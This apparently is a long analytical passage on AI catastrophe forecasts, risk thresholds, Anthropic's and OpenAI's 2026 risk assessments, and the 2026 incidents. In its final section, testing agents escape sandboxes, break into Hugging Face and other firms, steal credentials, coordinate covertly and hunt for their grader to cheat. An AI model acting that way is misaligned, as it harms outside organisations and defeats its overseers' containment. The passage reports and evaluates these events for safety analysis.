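On average, the experts gave these four outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models probably caused all four, so they are much weaker evidence for the experts than four independent successes would be.

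The forecasters greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't sceptical of new technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes.

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. A clear correlation would have been some reason to trust the more accurate side. Without one, these results didn't settle whether the superforecasters' 2% or the experts' 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is nearer the truth. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

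### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether longer discussion would bring the two sides together. It reports that in April and May 2023 it paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation, by 2100. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them does not show how divided opinion is in general.

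After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the worried group's median estimate moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

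Faster progress in AI would not resolve the disagreement between the two groups either. Both already thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically valuable thinking by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). The newer LEAP forecasts support the same conclusion. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median LEAP expert gives a 1% chance of losing 10% of humanity by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. A panel that has again underestimated progress might therefore need to triple its figure for 2030 and double its figure for 2100. The doubled figure would still be only half of the worried group's 20%, and it is for a less extreme disaster.

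The two groups differed mainly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI and the worried group 40%.

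### Why accuracy may not carry over to rare events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Anyone can check this with a few hundred forecasts of election results or share prices. For rare events such as disasters, a few years in which none happens is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. The probability that none of 38 independent disasters happens is 96% if each has a 0.1% chance and 68% if each has a 1% chance, so a record without disasters would barely reveal a tenfold error.

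Common measures of accuracy hide such errors as well. One of them, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty for getting the probability wrong is

(q − p)²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 70% receives an expected penalty of 0.01. One who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% receives a penalty of 0.000081, about 120 times smaller, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. A person or a language model could therefore lead a forecasting table while underestimating the probability of every rare event tenfold.

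Ordinary questions also reward predicting that nothing will change, a habit that may fail for catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would nearly always be right about AI catastrophe in any given year, whether the yearly risk was 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned of this problem in general terms in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, writing that tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is slow and nobody has good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome.

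The strongest critics conclude that governments shouldn't use these numbers at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, argues that the estimates don't come from a validated method, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a probability alone can't provide. The essay objects specifically to forecasts of existential risk from AI. It accepts numerical forecasting in other areas and describes LEAP as valuable.

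### Can language models do better?

AIRO's claim to accuracy rests largely on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, a company whose software searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

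Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024, when individual superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute itself says the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the questions drawn from prediction markets, for which forecasters receive the current market price. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median hadn't beaten it either, so the result is as much a reason to be cautious about the test as about the models.

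Even if AI models matched human forecasters on ForecastBench, that would support AIRO's estimates only indirectly. ForecastBench consists of ordinary questions, so a model could misjudge the probability of a rare event tenfold with little effect on its score. AIRO also picks its models for general capability rather than forecasting record, and all four at launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models may have learned from published human forecasts. The similarity between AIRO's 0.47% and LEAP's 0.3% is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right.

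### Reasons to listen to good forecasters anyway

One reason to rely on these forecasters is that members of the public did much worse in the 2022 tournament, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the level of the bottom 3%. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by roughly another standard deviation over individual forecasts, which is a reason to give more weight to a panel's median than to the opinion of any one person, however senior. For example, Harford mentions that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Hubinger may be right, but a single estimate like this has no comparable record of accuracy behind it.

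Good forecasters have also erred in both directions about AI. They underestimated benchmark scores in 2022 but overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. Because their errors don't show a consistent bias, there is no obvious correction that would turn 0.3% into 20%.

Forecasts of smaller harms test a panel better than forecasts of benchmark scores, because smaller harms are closer to catastrophe and people can observe them. Harford makes this argument for AIRO, which also forecasts losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses and of an event with 50 deaths can be checked within a few years. Accurate forecasts would show that a panel understands how AI causes ordinary damage. They would be weaker evidence that it can forecast the death of 800 million people, which might happen in a quite different way.

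Based on the records so far, a panel's median is usable for now as a rough starting point, though it may be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. The headline forecasts cover all AI systems in the world, so a developer deciding whether to release a model would have to compare the probability if it releases the model with the probability if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that language models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

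## Judging whether a risk is acceptable

Deciding whether a company should release an AI system requires a judgment about how much risk is too much, as well as a probability from a forecasting panel or a scenario model. Some older industries have set numerical limits on acceptable risk.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years flies 75,000 hours in total, so its chance of ever having a particular failure of this kind must be no more than about 1 in 13,000.

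Engineers usually explain the figure as a share of a limit on total risk. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours from all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible failures of this severity and gave each one a hundredth of the limit, or 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

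The UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. Limits vary between countries even for the same technology. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US operators must keep the risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter.

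The UK limits apply to the risk that one person faces, which makes them a poor guide to catastrophes. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk would be exactly at the upper limit, yet the expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. Even at 1 in a million, the "broadly acceptable" level, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

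Recent forecasts look bad even by the individual standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. An average person's chance of dying this way is then at least 0.3% × 10%, or 0.03%, over about four and a half years. That comes to roughly 1 in 15,000 a year, which is much closer to the "unacceptable" limit than to the "broadly acceptable" one. (The forecast covers every AI system in the world, and a regulator would judge one plant at a time.)

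Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set the limits for food and medicines too, while companies have to show that their products meet them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

When a risk falls between the UK regulator's two limits, the regulator expects operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than the risk reduction is worth.

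Suppose a plant exposes each of 5,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, for a total of 0.05 expected deaths a year. A second cooling pump would halve the risk and last 40 years, so it would prevent one expected death. If the regulator values that at £2 million, the operator has to buy the pump if it costs £1 million. It would probably have to buy the pump at £3 million too, but could refuse at £200 million, because it can refuse only when the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, not just larger.

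ALARP is attractive for AI because assessors need only estimate how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk, not the total risk. For catastrophes, however, even that is very hard, because a safeguard can be worth its cost even if it reduces the risk by too little for any existing test of a model to detect. If a month's delay for further safety work costs a company $500 million, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 20,000.

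The principle also needs an upper limit on risk. Without one, a company could accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe on the grounds that reducing it further would be too expensive.

### What it means for a verdict to be correct

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable always involves a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs in setting a risk limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Ethical views affect the answers. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, although expected deaths alone would give no reason to treat those places differently.

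Later events don't prove a verdict right or wrong either. A government that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster on 1,000 separate occasions should expect about one disaster, and when it comes, the government may still think it chose the right limit.

Reviewers can still check whether the verdict follows from the criterion, which the assessors should have stated before they saw the estimate, and whether it still holds given the uncertainty in the estimate. People with quite different values could recognise that a developer is making a mistake if it accepts a risk because its best guess is just below the limit and ignores a range that extends far above it.

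### How the same estimate can pass and fail

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its system causes a catastrophe. Its experts are 90% confident that the true chance lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and they describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier ransomware simulation.

The median is halfway between the two ends on a scale of multiples:

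median = √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.00003, or about 3 in 100,000

The mean depends on the width of the range as well. For a lognormal distribution, the width is measured by σ, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two ends, divided by 3.29 for a 90% range:

σ = ln(1,000) / 3.29 ≈ 2.1

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000

| Summary of the estimate | Value | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
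|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Mean | 3 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Top of the 90% range | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, by a factor of ten |

By the experts' own estimate, there is about a 29% chance that the true risk is above the limit.

The mean is usually the better summary for a decision. If 10,000 systems each had a true risk drawn at random from this distribution, about three would cause a catastrophe each year. Multiplying the median by 10,000 gives only 0.3, because the median gives no extra weight to the few systems that are very dangerous. US nuclear regulators also ask for means when they compare risk estimates with their limits.

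But about two thirds of the mean comes from the 5% of the distribution above 1 in 1,000. The experts have said only that the risk probably isn't that high, so the shape of the curve there is an assumption. If they decided that the risk might be even smaller and lowered the bottom of their range to 1 in 10 million, the median would fall to 1 in 100,000 but the mean would rise to about 5 in 10,000. The possibility of a smaller risk is not by itself a good reason to accept a higher estimate of the danger.

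A developer can avoid some of this trouble by deciding how to summarize its risk estimate when it sets the limit. If it decides afterwards, it can choose the summary that gives the verdict it prefers, even if the estimate itself is honest.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity that the EU Code of Practice also allows. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that its rankings can be worse than random when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones.

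For example, a risk matrix might have two levels of likelihood and two of severity. A hazard is "likely" if it has more than a 10% chance of happening in a year, and "severe" if it would cost more than $1 billion. Hazards that are both likely and severe are rated "high", those that are severe but unlikely are rated "medium", and all others are rated "low". The hazards below are invented.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Damage | Expected loss per year | Rating |
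|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 50% | $0.9 billion | $450 million | Low |
| Regional power cut | 1% | $20 billion | $200 million | Medium |
| Theft of customer records | 12% | $1.1 billion | $132 million | High |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion | Medium |

The matrix ranks the first three hazards in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses.

A defender of the matrix can reply that expected loss isn't the only reasonable standard. People may care more about avoiding one enormous loss than many moderate ones, because an enormous loss can be impossible to recover from. The power cut is about 22 times as costly as the fraud, and the fraud is 50 times as likely, so placing the power cut higher makes sense for anyone who thinks it would be more than 50 times as bad.

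The same reasoning counts against the rest of the table. Someone averse to extreme harm would never rank stolen records above a pandemic, yet the matrix does because the theft is slightly above the cutoff on both scales. It also gives a $20 billion loss the same rating as a $5 trillion one, since both are "severe". An organisation that wants to give extra weight to catastrophes would do better to state the weight and apply it to every hazard.

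### Several risks, one verdict

Risk limits also have to account for the combined risk. The aviation rule did this by dividing the total allowed risk among 100 possible failures. Frontier AI companies generally judge each risk separately and, as Ziosi and colleagues noted, rarely explain how they would judge the combined risk.

Suppose a company accepts anything below a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and assesses three independent risks at 0.9% each. All three pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is

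1 − 0.991³ ≈ 2.7%

If the company had meant 1% as a limit on the total, it could have allowed each risk a third of a percentage point, and all three would have failed. Even then, the budget would not cover unlisted hazards unless the company reserved part of it for them.

### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed verdicts of this kind. Its August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report deals with three threat models, or general routes to catastrophe: misaligned AI acting in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives a formal argument only for the first.

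Anthropic defines the misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It divides the risk into three parts, depending on whether the misalignment is already known, unknown but "pervasive" (present over a wide range of situations, so that tests should reveal it), or unknown and "context-dependent" (present only in conditions that tests might miss). Each part is a product:

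risk = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Eight claims then support an overall rating. The blogger thezvi quotes each claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* and disputes several. The table's last column shows which stage of a risk assessment each part belongs to.

| Part of the argument | What Anthropic concludes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pathways to catastrophe | They include planting backdoors in code and corrupting safety research | Identification |
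| Claim 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Estimation |
| Claim 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Estimation |
| Claim 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Estimation |
| Claim 4 | Expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low, with less confidence | Estimation |
| Claims 5 and 6 | Safeguards are likely to prevent the harm, or "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is pervasive | Estimation |
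| Claim 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Identification |
| Claim 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, so the analysis can leave it out | Identification, resting on an estimate |
| Overall rating | "Low" | Estimation, in words |
| Costs and benefits | Anthropic's continued development of AI is worth the risk | Evaluation |

Most of the argument is therefore estimation, and Anthropic has been fairly open about this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), from which the name "risk report" comes, did not claim that the company had achieved a level of risk set in advance.

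Verbal probabilities make the product hard to check. One reader might take "very unlikely" in claim 3 to mean 1%, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 to mean that safeguards would prevent 75% of the harm. The remaining expected harm is then 1% × 25%, or 0.25%, of a catastrophe. Another reader might choose 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%. Both readings fit the words, but the results differ by a factor of nine. According to thezvi, the overall ratings have no strict definitions either. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators seem to use qualitative limits of this kind very rarely.

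Verbal ratings also make it hard to follow a risk over time. In 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A later Anthropic report called it "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't show how much it rose. In August, Anthropic changed the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

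Anthropic wrote that its eight claims by themselves probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Raising the rating was sensible, because the incidents had given Anthropic reason to doubt the argument. It is less clear how the claims could support "very low", since claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could answer that the total excludes engineered misalignment, but then the overall rating covers less than its name suggests.

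**The claim of completeness.** Claim 7 is about U, the risk from unlisted hazards. If the eight pathways are representative of everything that could go wrong, showing that each is unlikely is some evidence that the rest are too. thezvi objects that Anthropic chose the pathways and then designed its defences with them in mind. The pathways would be good evidence about other dangers only if they resembled a "held out test set" (examples the designers had not seen).

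The threat model also excludes harm from honest mistakes and careless code. In thezvi's view, this is too narrow, because much of the damage in the recent failures at OpenAI was incidental to what the AI agents were trying to do. Cyberattacks aren't one of the three threat models, although cyber incidents are what raised the rating.

Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about covert abilities, which are hard to observe by definition, and that if claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too. Errors in the argument would therefore tend to occur together. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, even a modest chance that claim 1 is false could account for most of the risk. Anthropic also worries that dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow, and it limits the misalignment assessment to models that already exist.

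In the biological section, Anthropic estimates the probability of an attack with a new kind of weapon much worse than Covid-19. It gives each capable group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives a 1 in 200,000 chance per group per decade, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the totals are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which are the lowest and highest estimates that thezvi mentions.

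If that range were the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the median would be 1 in 1,000 per decade and the mean about 1 in 190. Anthropic writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects these weapons to be at least ten times as damaging. At the top of the range, 0.2% a year, expected damage would be at least twice that of Anthropic's Covid example. At the bottom, it would be 400 times smaller than at the top. These figures appear to describe the total risk, not just the part that Anthropic's models add, so they don't contradict its rating of biological risk as low but not negligible, though a reader would need to know the probability and damage behind that rating to interpret "low".

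thezvi thinks the estimates are too low, partly because major states have built such weapons before. Because Anthropic published the three factors, he can at least say which ones he would change.

When it evaluates these risks, Anthropic weighs them against the good it believes it does as a leading AI company, including its cautious release of Claude Mythos Preview, its support for some safety laws and the information it publishes. thezvi sees some merit in this but notes that Anthropic can't be objective about it. Most of these benefits also come from the company's existence and would hardly change if it held back one model, so they can't show that any particular release was worth its risk, though they might justify staying in business.

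The "low" rating doesn't determine the company's decisions. Axios reports that Anthropic does not plan to release the more powerful internal model it calls "Model 2" and that it isn't slowing development broadly, and the rating is compatible with both choices.

### When the threshold changes

Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

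A model that gives significant uplift would presumably "significantly help". On a plain reading, Anthropic's models may have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, so the verdict depends on the change of wording. This resembles the case of the ransomware developer who switched to a more convenient baseline after seeing the estimate.

A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. Here, the old wording was vague, and the new wording describes a more specific way for AI to cause a disaster. thezvi accepts replacing experts as a reasonable scenario to prioritize, though he worries about considering only one. He also thinks companies must be able to relax their rules when they learn something, since otherwise they would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants relaxing a rule to require much stronger justification than it does now, especially when a company is about to cross the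 threshold. A simple remedy would be for companies to publish their conclusions under both the old and new wording whenever they change a threshold.

The threshold for automated research is easier to apply. It is met if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic says that its research is significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also tests whether models can diagnose problems that its researchers once solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can compare those two figures, but 85% may not be the right one, and The Next Web reports that the company's clearest tests no longer register improvements. Anthropic rated this risk "low" as well, with less confidence than before.

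### OpenAI and the burden of proof

OpenAI handled uncertainty differently that summer. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

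Under a rule like this, a company treats a model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. In the lognormal example, the company would compare the limit with the top of the range instead of the median or the mean. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear and aviation regulation does.

The case for such a rule rests on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of restricting a safe model and L the cost of releasing a dangerous one without restrictions. Restricting it is better when

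p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If releasing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the company should restrict any model with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being dangerous, even though this would restrict many safe models.

Nobody can rule out a risk completely, so a company has to decide how small the remaining chance must be. If it never states a figure, it can call a 5% chance "ruled out" in one case and not in another. Similarly, Anthropic raised the rating in its report by one step to allow for uncertainty, without first saying how much uncertainty one step accounts for.

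OpenAI's rule also determines only which capability level applies. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the critical level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The company had therefore judged the risk acceptable with these restrictions. That judgment was the actual risk evaluation, and it did not use the "cannot rule out" standard. Applying a strict standard of proof to the danger is of limited use if the standard for the safeguards is more relaxed.

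### Outside reviews

Outsiders can check whether a verdict follows from its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It also received passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public text, an internal review, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's section did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers who rely on the section's argument should therefore have less confidence in the conclusion, though it may still be true. METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the section, and it recommends the original version because it covers the text as Anthropic first submitted it. In this case, an outside review seems to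 have led to changes in the document.

The August report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an external review, but thezvi and The Next Web report that it has not done so. Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude, which raised some of the same concerns as thezvi. Claude can find gaps in an argument as well as many people can, but it is not an independent judge of whether Claude is safe.

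*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines what companies do with test results from outsiders. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and testing organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, they picked out 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

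Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if the company had documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding.

This demanding definition probably makes the companies look less responsive than they are. A developer might fix a weakness before the tester publishes it, or include the fix in a routine update without crediting anyone. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored, and the true share could be much lower. But it is a fair measure of what the public can verify. A company that says it takes outside tests seriously could show this by naming the finding behind each change, which would take very little effort.

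Governments responded to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those responses involved binding action. The study contrasts this with industries such as food, drugs and transport, and recommends formal rules on access, response and follow-up. For now, an outside tester can show that a company's verdict is based on a mistake, but in nearly every case the company decides whether to change the verdict.

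## What the incidents of 2026 showed about earlier assessments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Neither company had intended the agents to reach a real target. Both had published assessments of their models earlier in the year, so outsiders can compare what the companies expected with what happened.

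### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

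The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

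The agents were mainly looking for information about the program that scored their work, but the attack did not improve their scores. They had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks and wrongly assumed that the program would also check how they had obtained those answers.

### What OpenAI had assessed beforehand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the intrusion. It rates Sol's hacking ability as "high", one level below "critical", and reports that in tests Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". It also reports that Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than the previous model, though the absolute rates were low.

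OpenAI had listed behaviour close to that seen at Hugging Face. The card's examples of serious misbehaviour include getting around security controls. In one case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running, and Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

The incident doesn't show whether the card underrated Sol's hacking ability. The card covers three released models but not the internal model that did most of the damage. One Sol agent made a Hugging Face server run its code, but it copied a method another agent had already used, so we can't tell whether Sol could have carried out the whole attack alone. OpenAI still rated Sol "high" in the system card for its August update.

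The card supported a decision to release Sol with safeguards. The intrusion followed from a different decision to test models internally with fewer safeguards and rely on the sandbox to contain them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the sandbox's controls were meant to address risks such as unauthorised network activity. The company had identified that hazard and tested the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. The main failure was therefore OpenAI's mistaken assumption that the sandbox would work.

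Cooperation between the agents comes closer to a missed hazard, since OpenAI calls it "unexpected", but some staff had identified it before testing resumed in July. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed this later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the messages were, and the assessment behind the restart did not include the hazard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

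The card's "low" rates for coding agents may also have been too low for test conditions, even if they were correct for ordinary use. OpenAI based them on simulations of its staff's ordinary work. After the incident, it found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that accompany its public products. Suppose 1 in 100,000 agents would attempt an intrusion with those instructions and software, and 1 in 1,000 would do so under test conditions. With 20,000 agents, OpenAI would expect 0.2 attempts in the first case and 20 in the second.

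### The three organisations Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems, at three organisations. The earliest incident dates from April.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

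These models could reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that its target was real, whereas the internal model stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

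The Next Web reports that in February, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't show that this rating was wrong. Anthropic also considers them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

The incidents show that Anthropic and its partner relied on a safeguard that wasn't there. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also admits that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", which suggests a low estimate of the risk, though Anthropic gives no figure.

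The public record doesn't establish whether anyone at Anthropic had listed this hazard. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of such an incident. The office also asked which models and what period the 141,006 runs cover.

Anthropic runs so many tests that even a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, was enough to affect three organisations. The six runs also weren't independent. All six involved the same partner's environment, and four involved the same fictional scenario, so one mistake in setting up a test can make many runs dangerous at once.

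### Was capability testing an overlooked hazard?

Both companies had removed safeguards on purpose, because a filter that blocks hacking would also block the ability being tested. Testers therefore instruct a model with its full abilities to attack something, which makes testing an obvious candidate for a list of hazards.

METR's investigation supports this. According to ExploitGym's creators, roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. METR found that an impossible task drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and some had large enough budgets to keep going for days. OpenAI's figures point the same way. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

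(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and METR could not rule out that Sol's account was misleading.

The companies also seem to have given too little weight to the risks of testing. OpenAI was already using software to read models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

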